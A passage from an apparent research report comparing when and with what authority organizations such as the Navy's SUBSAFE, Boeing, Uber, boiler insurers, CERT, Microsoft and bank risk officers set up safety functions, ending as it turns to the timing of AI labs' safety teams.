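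The FAA accepted all 53 of the experts' recommendations, according to its *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024). Congress hadn't asked the experts to investigate particular accidents, but one had happened just before they finished.

On 5 January 2024, an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 was climbing out of Portland, Oregon, when a panel covering an unused exit flew off. The sudden loss of pressure injured seven passengers and a flight attendant, none of them seriously. The NTSB's *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025) explains that the four bolts that should have held it in place were missing. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the panel in September 2023 to reach damaged rivets and closed it the next day. The specialists who were supposed to do this work weren't at work when it was closed,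 and nobody filled in the required paperwork, so no inspector checked the job.

The NTSB blamed inadequate training, guidance and oversight of the factory workers. It also judged that Boeing's safety management system had been inadequate for the two years before the accident, although the FAA had accepted the system in 2020 as meeting its standards. NTSB staff said the system had been running for only two years when Boeing built the airplane and was still under development, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). Boeing had agreed to adopt such a system eight years before it built the airplane.

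The NTSB also criticized the FAA, which audited Boeing's manufacturing more than 50 times a year without clear standards for what each audit should cover. The NTSB's recommendations in *In-flight structural failure, Alaska Airlines flight 1282* included another independent review of the safety culture at Boeing's commercial airplane business.

### Was the problem lateness or weak authority?

Lateness explains little of the difference, because all three organizations made their main changes about equally late. The Navy began SUBSAFE 22 months after it commissioned Thresher, and the program still worked. Uber created its safety department somewhere between 18 and 27 months after it started carrying passengers in its test cars in September 2016. Boeing announced its new safety organization 28 months after the MAX entered service.

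Authority fits the results better, but only if people can use it. Before the MAX crashes, Boeing's FAA representatives already had the formal power to refuse approval of its designs, but Boeing employed them and controlled their pay. Barkett and colleagues see loss of practical independence as what their cases have in common, and this seems to explain Boeing's trouble better than either a late start or a missing veto.

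The most telling contrast may be that an undocumented repair to a certified system leaves the Navy with no basis under SUBSAFE for letting a submarine sail, while an undocumented repair at Boeing's factory meant that an airplane skipped an inspection. The Navy's rule gives everyone who wants the submarine to leave on time a reason to keep good records, though officials can't ask for the paperwork on a job they don't know about.

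The Navy's results have other plausible explanations. The Navy operates the submarines it certifies, and many of the designers and senior managers go to sea on the trials. It has no competitor racing it to market, and it builds far fewer submarines than Boeing builds airliners. SUBSAFE covers only flooding and recovery, so its requirements are easier to define than "all aspects of product safety". A company that copied the Navy's organization chart might therefore not get the same results.

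The Navy has also had far longer than Boeing to make its changes work. Scorpion sank about five years after SUBSAFE began, when the program hadn't yet reached every submarine. One loss in five years was not clearly better than the old average of one every three years. Anyone who judged SUBSAFE in 1968 might have called it a failure, and the experts who criticized Boeing were looking at changes only about four years old. Boeing's reforms may look better in time, but the missing bolts and the employees' doubts about the reporting system are good reasons for concern now.

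These cases can't show how much an earlier start would help, because none of the three organizations had a safety function that was both early and clearly able to stop the work. Nobody can tell whether one would have saved Thresher's crew or Herzberg. It is also unclear whether Uber's new department was strong enough, because the company sold the unit before the department faced a serious test. The safest conclusion is that a safety function can still work if it starts late, provided that its staff can hold up the work without risking their own pay or careers.

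### The five facts

| | Navy: SUBSAFE, 1963 | Uber: safety department, 2018 | Boeing: Product and Services Safety, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Milestone* | Thresher commissioned, August 1961 | First passengers in test cars, September 2016 | 737 MAX enters service, May 2017 |
| *Lead* | Minus 22 months; the safety office became independent only in 1985 | Minus 18 to 27 months; a technical safety team already existed | Minus 28 months; employees acting for the FAA were in place about 8 years before the milestone |
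| *Trigger* | 129 deaths aboard Thresher | Herzberg's death, then internal and outside reviews | 346 deaths in two crashes, then a review by the board |
| *Authority* | Forbid: a submarine can't sail without the agreement of the safety office and the technical authority | Advise: any employee could ask for testing to stop, but the department had no stated veto | Mixed: the organization reviewed and investigated, while employees acting for the FAA could refuse approvals |
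| *Independence* | Fairly high: separate from the program managers, but in the same directorate as one of the certifying officials | Moderate: separate from operations, development and testing, but inside the same business unit | Mixed: a direct line to the board, but managers could still affect the pay of employees acting for the FAA |

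## What pushes an organization to create a safety function?

Fatal accidents prompted the largest safety changes at NASA, the Navy, Uber and Boeing, but the Chicago physicists and the genetic engineers acted without such an accident. The table lists seven pressures that lead organizations to appoint safety staff, and what must continue for each one to last.

| Trigger | Example | What keeps the pressure up |
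|---|---|---|
| The organization's own accident | The Navy after Thresher | People remembering it |
| Someone else's accident | Chicago physicists who knew what radium had done to dial painters | People remembering it, usually less vividly |
| Law | Congress ordering NASA to open safety offices after the Apollo fire | Inspections and penalties |
| Insurance | Steam boilers | The insurer's next bill for an explosion |
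| Customers | Microsoft in 2002 | Buyers who can go elsewhere |
| Imitation | Networks that copied the first computer emergency team | Rivals keeping their own teams |
| Beliefs of founders or senior engineers | Paul Berg giving up his tumor-virus experiment; some AI labs' founders | The believers staying in charge |

Most organizations face several of these pressures at once, so it is hard to tell which one mattered. The boiler insurers, the computer emergency team and Microsoft are useful examples because none of them was responding to a fatal accident of its own.

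### Insurers and steam boilers

In the 1850s, steam boilers in the United States exploded almost once every four days, according to *The History of Hartford Steam Boiler*, an insurance company's account of its own origins. In 1865, an explosion on the Mississippi steamboat Sultana killed more than 1,800 people. Many factory owners regarded explosions as acts of God and expected to lose a worker or two.

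The members of a discussion club in Hartford, Connecticut, thought that regular inspection would prevent many of these explosions, but it was hard to get owners to pay for it. On 30 June 1866 they founded the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company (HSB) to sell inspection and insurance together. The insurance would give owners a reason to accept an inspector. It would also, as HSB puts it, guarantee the quality of the inspection, because the company would lose money if its inspector missed a crack.

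Boiler inspection and insurance began earlier in England. Fitch's *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*, from around the company's fiftieth anniversary, recounts that a disastrous explosion in 1854 led to a public meeting and then to an association in Manchester that inspected boilers but paid nothing if one exploded. In 1859 another English company added an insurance policy to the inspections.

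Hartford initially charged 1 to 1.5 percent of the sum insured per year, depending partly on the steam pressure. Insuring a two-boiler plant at 80 pounds of pressure for $4,000 would have cost $40 a year. The company insured only boilers in good repair. By April 1869 it had about 2,500 boilers under its care, and one was slightly damaged in the month covered by its latest report, according to Scientific American's *Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance*.

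It helped that the inspectors were independent of the factory. In a letter, one inspector reported finding sediment eight inches deep in a boiler, so hard that someone had to break it up with a hammer and chisel. The factory's engineer had said he cleaned the boilers three days earlier and objected to another examination. Scientific American's *The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company* printed the letter in 1871 as an example of what happens when an owner leaves everything to his engineer.

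Fitch estimated that inspection took up about half of a boiler insurer's premium income. He warned that an insurer who tried to save much on it would probably lose more through explosions. An insurer with thousands of boilers would see its losses rise fairly soon if it cut inspections, whereas NASA's managers could cut safety staff after a run of quiet years and see no harm until the next disaster. In 1915 inspectors reported 178,992 defects, considered 22,077 of them dangerous, and found 40 boilers with no pressure gauge.

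These figures don't show how many explosions the inspectors prevented. Many of the defects would never have caused one, and careful owners were probably more likely to buy insurance. But repairing 22,000 dangerous faults a year very likely prevented some explosions.

Insurance also left gaps. Early policies covered boilers, machinery and buildings but not the people nearby, although the same inspection protected both. Railroads mostly didn't insure their locomotive boilers, which often exploded and sometimes wrecked the whole engine. These explosions became noticeably rarer only after a federal agency, the Interstate Commerce Commission, required its approval for the boilers' design, construction and inspection. Fitch had only a year or two of figures on this decline, but they suggest that the law can improve safety among owners who don't buy insurance.

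Hartford's inspectors worked outside the factories they visited, so by this report's definition they weren't the factories' safety function. But they had more power than many internal safety offices, because they could withhold insurance until the owner made repairs. The owner could still run the boiler uninsured.

### The Morris worm and the first computer emergency team

On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that copied itself across the early internet. It got into computers by guessing weak passwords and exploiting flaws in common software, including a mail program. Before installing itself, it checked whether a copy was already running. Morris expected administrators to fake a "yes" to keep it out, so he had it install itself anyway one time in seven. This happened so often that copies piled up until the computers were too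 slow to use.

A common but rough estimate is that the worm reached 6,000 of the 60,000 computers then on the internet. It destroyed no files, and nobody died. Programmers at several universities worked out how to stop it within a day or two, but they had trouble telling everyone else, partly because many administrators had disconnected their computers from the network that carried the instructions.

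The Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, had paid for much of the internet's development. Within weeks it funded a Computer Emergency Response Team, or CERT, at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. The team took reports of break-ins and software flaws, found people who could fix them, and sent out warnings. It couldn't make anyone install a fix. Other networks and governments soon set up similar teams, and in 1990 several of them formed an international association.

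CERT began 19 years after the first message crossed the internet's predecessor, the ARPANET, but almost three years before the World Wide Web opened to the public. The worm was therefore a warning that did limited harm, because the network was still small. It embarrassed the people who ran the network and was too public to dismiss as a local fault. Because the worm had exposed poor communication, DARPA funded a team to improve communication but did not give it the power to keep insecure software off the network.

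### Microsoft and its customers

In July 2001 a worm called Code Red infected more than 350,000 computers running Microsoft's web server software. Another worm, Nimda, followed in September. Microsoft had already published fixes for the flaws the worms exploited, but many customers hadn't installed them. After Nimda, the research firm Gartner advised businesses hit by both worms to look into replacing Microsoft's web server. Competing software was available, some of it free.

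On 15 January 2002 Bill Gates, Microsoft's chairman, sent all employees a memo on "trustworthy computing". He argued that new features would be worth little if customers didn't trust the software, and told staff to choose security over features when the two conflicted. The next month Microsoft stopped most work on Windows to train about 8,500 people and search the existing code for flaws.

Microsoft already had security staff, including a team that had handled reports of flaws since 1998. Gates's memo gave security staff more influence over products before release. In 2004 the company required most of its major products to go through a set of security steps, ending with a review by a central security team. A product group that disagreed with the reviewers could appeal to senior executives.

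Two more large worms spread through Microsoft software in 2003 despite the new process. The separate organization responsible for trustworthy computing lasted twelve years, longer than many safety functions. In 2014, Microsoft divided its work among other groups during a round of layoffs but kept the compulsory steps.

Gates had other reasons to act besides pressure from customers. The worms had exploited flaws in Microsoft's own products, and the attacks of 11 September 2001 had made people more worried about security. But Microsoft sold to large businesses, so it had good reason to listen when they talked of leaving. Customer pressure works best when the buyer suffers from the fault, notices it and has an alternative. It would have done little for Elaine Herzberg, because she wasn't Uber's customer.

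### Appointing someone and paying for them

Researchers can study what leads many organizations to create an oversight role by looking at ethics officers in large companies. These officers' job is to prevent misconduct rather than engineering accidents, so any lesson for engineers is indirect. In *Strategic CSR*, David Chandler (2018) distinguishes compliance officers, who tell employees what the law forbids, such as which payments count as bribes, from ethics officers, who try to build a company where people wouldn't offer bribes even without the rule. Many firms now combine the two roles.

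Few companies had an ethics officer before the late 1980s. *Ethics Officers Gaining Acceptance at Many Firms, Survey Reveals* (Kamm, 1993) describes a survey sent to 986 of the largest US companies. Of the 205 that replied, 65, or almost a third, had an ethics officer, but firms without one may have been less likely to reply. The reasons they gave for creating the post included past offenses, media scrutiny, an initiative among defense contractors, and federal sentencing guidelines introduced in 1991. The guidelines didn't require companies to create the post, but a convicted company could get a lighter sentence if it had a senior employee responsible for enforcing the law.

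Of the companies without an ethics officer, 95 percent had no plans to appoint one. Some said that everyone was an ethics officer, and others said that they saw no ethics problems.

Chandler's *Organizational Susceptibility to Institutional Complexity* (2014) examines how companies created and supported the post of ethics and compliance officer between 1990 and 2008. Events that affected many firms explained when companies adopted the post, meaning that they created it and appointed someone. How much a company spent on implementing it was explained by events at that company. Chandler's earlier dissertation, *Organizations and ethics*, described the likely result as "conformity in adoption, but variance in implementation".

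When a scandal elsewhere gets heavy press coverage, a company without an ethics officer looks careless. It can fix that quickly by giving someone the title, but it has less reason to give that person staff, a budget or access to the board. Trouble at the company itself shows it the damage neglect can do, and makes regulators and journalists more likely to check what the officer actually does.

If engineering organizations behave the same way, when they open a safety office may reveal little about how seriously they take safety. An office founded because rivals had one could open well before a new capability is shown and still have only two employees. Wells Fargo, whose staff opened accounts customers hadn't asked for, and Volkswagen, which cheated on emissions tests, both had ethics and compliance officers, as the University of Kansas' *Ethics and compliance officers face challenges to their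 legitimacy, study finds* (2017) points out.

Outsiders can't easily tell a strong office from a weak one by counting reported problems. Chandler (2015), in *Why Institutions Matter*, found that companies with moderately resourced ethics officers had the most reported transgressions. Companies that spent either a lot or a little had few. He attributed this to good behavior at the high spenders, and to employees and outsiders no longer bothering to report anything at the low spenders. A company that starts funding its safety staff properly may therefore look worse for a while.

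### How long does a failure stay in the memory?

If an organization's own failures lead it to spend money on safety, how long does it keep spending? Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai studied this in 2010 using rocket launches, which suit the question because there are many of them and failures are hard to hide. According to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*, they analyzed more than 4,600 launches from nine countries between 1957 and 2004, of which 426 failed. They used logistic regression, which estimates how the chance of an event depends on several factors, to predict each launch's outcome from the organization's earlier successes and failures.

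Madsen and Desai found that organizations with past failures were less likely to fail again. They estimated that after a year, organizations kept 89 percent of what they had learned from failures but only 34 percent of what they had learned from successes.

A loss of 11 percent a year seems small, but it adds up. If the rate stays constant, the fraction left after *t* years is

0.89<sup>*t*</sup>

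This falls to about half after six years, and to 14 percent after 17 years, the time between the Challenger and Columbia accidents. The 14 percent is only a rough figure, since NASA is one organization and its memory probably didn't fade at a steady rate. But even on this fairly optimistic estimate, a safety office that depends on people remembering the accident that led to it loses half of its support in about six years.

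There is a serious problem with the method, however. Bennett and Snyder (2017), in *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, list Madsen and Desai's paper as an example of a standard approach that can find learning where there is none. The approach uses an equation like this one:

chance of failure = *a* + *b* × (past successes) + *c* × (past failures)

If *c* is negative, each past failure seems to make the next one less likely, but *c* also comes out negative for an organization that never learns and fails at random. If we group its attempts by how many failures came before them, each group, except perhaps the last, is a run of successes followed by one failure. Within each group, the failure always comes when the count of successes is highest, so *b* comes out positive, as if success caused failure. But the true failure rate isn't rising over time, so *c* has to come out negative to compensate.

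Bennett and Snyder tested the standard approach on random data with a constant 1 percent chance of failure. The result was statistically significant about half the time, when it should have been about 5 percent of the time. Applied to more than 111,000 American liver transplants, the approach suggested that hospitals learned from deaths, but the apparent effect was only about half as large as in comparable random data. When they instead checked what happened after a patient died within a day of surgery, the next patient at the same hospital was slightly more likely to die.

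Bennett and Snyder don't claim to have refuted Madsen and Desai, whose model differs in its details. For example, it allows old experience to fade, which may reduce part of the problem. But the estimates of 89 and 34 percent now look much less secure than they did in 2010. The committee that gave Bennett and Snyder an award concluded that case studies are more informative on this question than large samples analyzed without their corrections (Academy of Management, *Strategy Science Best Paper Award 2026*, 2026).

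In *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting* (2015), Pamela Haunschild, Francisco Polidoro and Chandler developed a theory from NASA's two shuttle accidents and tested it on 146 drug companies. Between 1997 and 2004, 48 of the companies had a serious drug error, according to UT Austin News' *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* (2016). These errors could lead to a drug's withdrawal, the regulator's refusal to approve it, or a prominent new warning on its label.

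After an error, drug companies applied for fewer patents, tested their drugs more and published more articles linked to new clinical trials. The researchers read this as a shift of attention from innovation to safety. They attribute the shift's later fading to staff turnover, new executives, reorganizations, pressure from investors and the complacency that follows a quiet period. Polidoro, one of the researchers, said that no observation in their sample showed a company keeping an equally sharp focus on both innovation and safety.

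Patents and trials are imperfect measures, because a company that has just lost a profitable drug may apply for fewer patents for lack of money, and a regulator may demand the extra tests. Still, the sample covers only eight years, so the fading must have begun within that time. The fading was slower at NASA, which was making large cuts in inspections about ten years after Challenger, and in the Navy, which found complacency about 20 years after Thresher.

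In *A Dynamic Model on Organizational Learning and Forgetting based on “Serious” Errors*, Liu and Triantis simulate organizations, assuming that each serious error raises attention to safety and that this attention otherwise declines in proportion to how much remains. The simulated organizations that emphasized safety had fewer errors and so learned less from failure. The simulation uses no new data, so it can't show how fast this happens in real companies. But it illustrates how safety offices founded after accidents can lose funding when they succeed, because there are fewer errors to remind the organization why it needs them.

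An organization can remind its own people of past accidents, as the Navy does when it plays the recording of a collapsing hull. It can also tie the safety function to a pressure that doesn't depend on memory. Boiler insurers have had a reason to inspect every year since 1866, whether or not anyone remembers the Sultana, and one of them, HSB, now has more than 1,200 engineers and inspectors.

### The five facts

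| | Hartford inspectors, 1866 | CERT, 1988 | Microsoft's security change, 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Milestone* | James Watt's steam engines, in the later 1700s | First ARPANET message, October 1969; the web opens to the public, August 1991 | Windows 95 goes on sale, August 1995 |
| *Lead* | Minus roughly a century | Minus 19 years over the first; plus almost 3 years over the second | Minus 77 months; a team handling reports of flaws began in 1998 |
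| *Trigger* | Other people's explosions, and engineers who saw insurance as a way to pay for inspection | A worm that disabled thousands of computers but killed nobody | Worms in Microsoft's products, and customers who might leave |
| *Authority* | Refuse insurance until the owner made repairs; the owner could run the boiler uninsured | Advise | Delay, from 2004: a central team reviewed major products before release, and executives settled disputes |
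| *Independence* | High: the insurer employed the inspectors and paid for what they missed | Fairly high: based at a university, but funded by the agency that had paid for much of the network | Moderate: separate from the product groups, but under the same executives |

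## Does a safety function reduce risk, and how much authority does it need?

One organization's record, even one as good as the Navy's under SUBSAFE, can't show whether its safety staff prevented accidents. A statistical test needs many organizations, the dates they appointed safety staff, and a measure of risk that doesn't require waiting for rare disasters. Banks come closest to providing all three.

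Most large banks have a chief risk officer, an executive who watches for ways the whole bank could suffer large losses. Listed US banks describe their top executives and board committees in annual filings, so researchers can work out roughly when each bank appointed a risk officer and how senior that person was. These banks' shares also trade daily, so researchers can measure how far the shares fall on bad days, even if the bank never fails.

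This evidence can't show that a safety office makes a reactor or an airliner safer. It mostly measures shareholder losses rather than injuries. Banks also make money by taking risks, so a good risk officer may sometimes recommend taking more, whereas there is no benefit in letting a submarine leak more. The bank studies don't compare risk officers appointed before a new product with those appointed after it, so they are more useful for judging authority than timing.

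### An index of risk controls

The finance researchers Ellul and Yerramilli (2010), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied the 74 largest listed bank holding companies in the United States, which held about 78 percent of the banking system's assets. They collected five facts about each company for each year:

- whether the risk officer was an executive officer
- whether the risk officer was among the five best-paid executives
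- the risk officer's pay as a share of the chief executive's
- whether any outside director on the board committee responsible for risk had worked in banking
- whether that committee met more often than the average one

They combined these five facts into a single index with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum that best captures what the facts have in common. This meant they did not have to choose the weights themselves. But the weights depend on which features tend to occur together, and those may not be the features that reduce risk.

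During the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, banks that had scored high in 2006 held fewer risky mortgage securities (bundles of home loans without backing from a government-sponsored agency). They also had a smaller share of bad loans.

Ellul and Yerramilli then followed the banks from 2000 to 2008 and compared each bank with itself over time. They measured *tail risk*, or how far a bank's shares fell on very bad days. When a bank's index rose by one standard deviation, its tail risk the next year was 0.62 standard deviations lower. If both measures followed a bell curve, this would be like a bank's controls going from average to better than those of 84 percent of banks, and its tail risk falling from average to lower than that of about 73 percent of them.

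That is a large effect, but it shrank when Ellul and Yerramilli (2012) revised the paper, a year before the *Journal of Finance* published it.

| | 2010 version | 2012 version |
|---|---|---|
| Banks | 74 | 72 |
| Years | 2000–2008 | 1995–2010 |
| Parts of the index | Five | Six, adding whether the bank had a risk officer at all |
| Tail risk | The bank's average share-price fall on the stock market's worst 5 percent of days | The same, on the bank's own worst 5 percent of days |
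| Fall in tail risk when a bank's index rises by one standard deviation | 0.62 standard deviations | About 0.19 standard deviations |
| Mortgage securities held in the crisis | Fewer at high-scoring banks | No clear difference after a fuller adjustment for size |

The two estimates of tail risk aren't strictly comparable, because the definition changed. In the newer one, an average bank's shares fell by 4.7 percent on its worst days, and a one-standard-deviation improvement in its controls would have reduced this to about 4.1 percent. Comparing different banks, instead of each bank with itself over time, gave a smaller reduction, to about 4.4 percent.

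Some of the crisis results held after the revision. Banks with high scores before the crisis still had fewer bad loans and smaller falls on their worst days. Their shares also did better in 2007 and 2008, but Ellul and Yerramilli found no link between the index and share returns in ordinary years, so investors may give a bank little reason to pay for strong controls until a crisis has started.

Wells Fargo, the bank in the unrequested-accounts scandal, had the highest score just before the crisis. Its score isn't necessarily a mistake, because the index is about controlling large losses to the bank. But this example shows that we may learn little from these results about harm to other people.

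### Why might a risk officer increase risk?

Pernell, Jung and Dobbin (2017), in *The Hazards of Expert Control*, found that appointing a risk officer could increase risk. They studied derivatives at the 157 largest US banks between 1995 and 2010. Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or whether a borrower defaults.

Banks with a chief risk officer were substantially more likely to use the riskiest derivatives, according to the University of Toronto, where Pernell worked. These included credit derivatives, as well as options and swaps that banks negotiated privately instead of buying on an exchange. Banks with risk officers weren't more likely to use futures and forwards, which are much older and safer. If these banks had simply been growing or trading more, they would probably have used more of both groups.

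The three sociologists suggest two explanations. The first is that risk officers had come to see their job as increasing profit. During the boom of the 1990s, some banks questioned whether they needed powerful risk managers, so the risk managers promised to maximize *risk-adjusted returns*, meaning profit relative to the risk taken. After a series of corporate scandals, the US government introduced new rules, including the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, and banks promoted these managers to show that they were complying.

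Specialists who handle compliance often exaggerate what a law requires, which makes their jobs more important. UC Irvine's *Be Careful What You Regulate* (2015) recounts Dobbin's argument that risk officers instead advertised their ability to satisfy the law while taking as much risk as the bank safely could. Pernell told Newswise that risk officers thought a margin for error "didn't serve shareholders".

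Suppose a bank could survive losing $100 million in a bad month. A cautious risk officer might stop traders once the bank's models predicted a worst loss of $70 million. An officer trying to maximize risk-adjusted returns might let them continue to $98 million. The bank could survive either predicted loss, but if the models underestimate losses by 5 percent, the second officer's limit could let it lose more than $100 million. Relying on such models is risky for new derivatives, because nobody has yet seen how these products behave in a crisis.

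The second explanation is that managers on the trading desks may have felt less need to police themselves once the bank had a senior executive in charge of risk. The sociologists call this *organizational licensing*. NASA had raised a similar worry when it defended its funding system.

Simple arithmetic shows how relaxing could cancel out the benefit of a safety office. If managers stop a fraction *m* of dangerous decisions themselves, and the office stops a fraction *s* of the rest, then

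share that gets through = (1 − *m*) × (1 − *s*)

Suppose a bank's managers stop 60 percent of bad risks on their own, and 40 percent get through. Adding a risk office that catches half of the remainder would cut this to 20 percent. But if the managers relax and stop only 10 percent, 45 percent get through, which is more than before the bank had the office. With these numbers, the office reduces the bad risks that get through only if managers still stop more than 20 percent.

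It is hard to tell which explanation matters more, and others may have contributed. *The Rise of Risky Derivatives* (Dobbin, 2016), which addresses the same question, also highlights the influence of other powerful groups. Many Canadian banks appointed risk officers before the crisis, yet they had far less trouble with derivatives. If appointing a risk officer were enough to make managers careless, Canadian managers should have become careless too. Pernell wondered whether Canadian risk officers had different goals, or whether chief executives and investors there kept them under better control. Canadian banks probably differed in other ways, so this is only a hint that the officers' goals mattered.

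Holding risky derivatives also doesn't necessarily lead to large losses. A bank can use a derivative to protect itself, and one that trades derivatives heavily may be careful elsewhere. In Ellul and Yerramilli's data, banks that traded more derivatives had, if anything, very slightly lower tail risk after adjusting for their other characteristics. So risk officers could have encouraged new derivatives while strong risk controls reduced a bank's worst losses.

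### What happened when the government required risk officers?

Banks usually choose whether to appoint a risk officer, which makes it hard to separate the officer's effect from the reasons for the appointment. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 gave researchers a way around this. It required listed bank holding companies with at least $10 billion in assets to have a board risk committee, and rules under the act required those with at least $50 billion to also have a chief risk officer. Banks had until 2015 to comply.

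Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2019), in *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*, compared banks that had to make a change with banks that already met the requirement. They estimated the effect as

effect = (change in risk at banks that had to act) − (change in risk at banks that already complied)

The subtraction removes anything that affected both groups equally, such as the end of the crisis or the act's other rules. The main measure of risk was how much a bank's share price varied from day to day.

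The study compared 14 banks that had to set up a committee with 38 that already had one. Risk fell in both groups, and the small difference between them could be due to chance. The study also looked for a sudden change in risk at the $10 billion threshold, because banks just above it should otherwise resemble those just below, and found none.

Surprisingly, risk at the four banks that had to appoint a risk officer rose relative to the 19 that already had one. The relative increase was 23 percent of the median bank's risk. But with only four banks in the first group, something unusual at one or two of them could have produced the result.

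The crisis years also distorted the comparison. In 2008 and 2009, risk rose more steeply at the banks that already had risk officers than at the four that did not. It therefore had further to fall afterwards, which made the four look worse. When Balasubramanyan and colleagues excluded those two years, the apparent increase in risk was no longer statistically significant. It is fairer to conclude that the requirement had no clear effect than that it made banks riskier.

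The experiment isolates cause and effect better than the earlier studies, but it tests only the effect of giving a risk committee or officer to a bank that had chosen not to have one. Such a bank can satisfy the law by appointing someone and ignoring them. This fits Chandler's finding that companies create ethics posts in response to outside events but fund them in response to internal ones. The researchers said they couldn't tell whether a bank that freely chose a committee would become safer.

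They did find that the average bank used the word "risk" 322 times in its annual filing in 2015, up from 170 times in 2005.

The two groups of researchers also defined "risk officer" differently. Ellul and Yerramilli included people with titles such as chief credit officer if they oversaw risk across the whole company, and by that count every bank in their sample had one by 2008. Balasubramanyan and colleagues required the word "risk" in the title, so they still found four large banks without one in 2010. Some of the banks that had to appoint an officer may therefore have already had someone doing much of the job, in which case the experiment partly tested a change of title.

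### Did the officer or the risk come first?

The most encouraging result outside the banking studies comes from *The impact of chief risk officer appointments on firm risk* (2022), which covers 435 listed US companies from 2006 to 2016. Companies that appointed a risk officer later had lower risk and ran more efficiently. The researchers had thought a risk officer might reduce efficiency by adding bureaucracy. The efficiency gains were larger in industries that changed quickly or faced many lawsuits.

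But these companies mostly chose when to appoint a risk officer, and a company that has just decided to be careful is likely to take several precautions at once. It might hire a risk officer, drop a dangerous supplier and replace old equipment in the same year, and risk would then fall even if the officer did nothing.

This problem of *reverse causation*, in which risk or attitudes to it lead to the appointment, can bias results in either direction. Companies in trouble may hire risk officers, which makes the officers look harmful. *Everyone loves a chief risk officer* recounts how banks rushed to hire them after losing money on subprime mortgages in the summer of 2007. Citigroup appointed one, and JPMorgan Chase soon followed. A researcher who compared banks that autumn would have found new risk officers at some of the banks with the worst problems, but the officers arrived after the losses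 and couldn't have caused them.

Likewise, a bank that plans to trade more derivatives has a good reason to appoint someone to oversee its traders. Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks with larger derivatives operations tended to have higher index scores. Some of the link that Pernell, Jung and Dobbin found could therefore reflect banks preparing for trading they had already decided to do.

Cautious banks may both take fewer risks and build stronger controls, which would make the controls look more useful than they are. Ellul and Yerramilli tested for this using the Russian financial crisis of 1998, which hurt many American banks. Controls improved across the industry over the following decade, but the banks with the largest losses in 1998 improved no more than the others and continued to have lower scores for their controls. If banks strengthened their controls when they discovered a weakness,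 these banks should have improved the most.

This suggests that some banks have a lasting tolerance for risk that affects both how they trade and whom they appoint. It also goes against the idea that trouble leads an organization to take safety more seriously, although an organization can more easily dismiss a brief fall in share prices caused by events in Russia than its own scandal or fatal accident.

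Comparing each bank with itself removes the effect of a permanently cautious culture, but not the effect of a bank becoming more cautious. The researchers therefore predicted each bank's controls from how much other banks of similar size had strengthened theirs between 1998 and 2000, since a bank's own growing caution couldn't have caused those changes at other banks. Banks with higher predicted scores still had lower tail risk, though the evidence was weaker and statistically significant only at the loosest of the usual thresholds.

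In 1999, Congress loosened restrictions on what banks could do, which may have affected large and small banks differently. If this changed their risks as well as their controls, even this method's prediction would reflect both. Ellul and Yerramilli acknowledge that it is very difficult to tell how much of the link comes from the controls themselves. Together, their tests make it likely that strong controls reduce risk somewhat, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

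### Is authority what makes the difference?

If risk officers reduce risk only when they have real power, that would explain why banks with high index scores did better while banks that had to comply with Dodd-Frank didn't. The index largely measures the risk officer's rank and pay, whereas the law only required banks to have a risk officer who reported to the right people.

Some risk managers have clearly lacked power. David Andrukonis, a risk manager at the mortgage company Freddie Mac, tried to warn senior managers about subprime loans before the crisis but couldn't stop them from buying more. In the study of 435 companies, more powerful risk officers brought larger gains in efficiency, but the researchers don't report larger reductions in risk.

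Authority can't be the whole explanation, however. The risk officers whom Pernell, Jung and Dobbin studied were senior bank executives, and the sociologists think these officers used their influence to promote derivatives. Giving more authority to people who want to take more risk will probably increase risk. JPMorgan had both a risk committee and a chief risk officer when one of its offices in London lost $6 billion in 2012, according to Bank Director's *Do Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer* (2012).

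Ellul and Yerramilli also replaced their index with two measures to find out which part of it mattered: the risk officer's pay relative to the chief executive's, and the experience and activity of the board's risk committee. During the crisis, lower tail risk and fewer bad loans were associated mainly with more experienced and active committees, while higher relative pay for the risk officer was associated mainly with higher profits. Over the whole period, the officer's relative pay helped explain differences in tail risk between banks, but neither measure had a clear effect when the researchers compared each bank with itself over time.

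This suggests that promoting the risk officer may not be enough, and that the officer may also need a board that understands the warnings and meets often enough to act on them. Alternatively, each measure may just be too crude to work alone. Companies only have to publish the pay of their five best-paid executives, so Ellul and Yerramilli had to guess how much many risk officers earned. At banks with no risk officer, they used the chief financial officer's pay where they could.

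Pay is a poor measure of authority, because a risk officer who can only advise may earn more than one with a veto. How the bank pays the officer may matter too. The researchers left out shares and stock options because an officer who profits when the bank takes risks has less reason to restrain the traders. NASA created a similar problem of independence by letting projects fund the staff who checked them.

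Even risk officers disagree about what authority they want. *Risk Management at Crunch Time* describes how some tried to become influential advisers on important business decisions, while others wanted the bank to include risk measurements when it judged performance. A manager of traders might take either kind of officer seriously, but neither approach necessarily gives the officer the power to stop a trade.

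None of these studies recorded whether the risk officer could advise, require consultation, delay or forbid, so they can't show how much authority is enough. The Navy is only one organization, but its experience is more informative on this point because its safety staff can keep a submarine in port.

The relaxation effect does give a reason to worry about safety offices that look more powerful than they are. In the earlier example, the office caught half of the dangerous decisions that managers missed. If it can only advise, and managers ignore half of its warnings, it stops only a quarter of them. More dangerous decisions then get through than with no office at all if the share that managers stop themselves falls from 60 percent to below 47 percent. If managers heeded every warning, that share would have to fall below 20 percent. If managers relax because a colleague has an impressive title,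 an organization that grants the title without the authority could end up less safe than one that appoints nobody.

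## When did the frontier AI labs create their safety teams?

OpenAI hired its first safety researcher more than six years before it released ChatGPT, but it announced a team to test its models for catastrophic dangers about 11 months after the release. It was therefore very early or somewhat late, depending on which staff one counts. The timing of the biologists' guidelines similarly depends on what one measures from, since they came after the first recombinant molecule but before the first product. The bank studies suggest that one can tell little about safety staff's authority from when they were appointed, but the dates do help show what the people running each lab worried about, and when.

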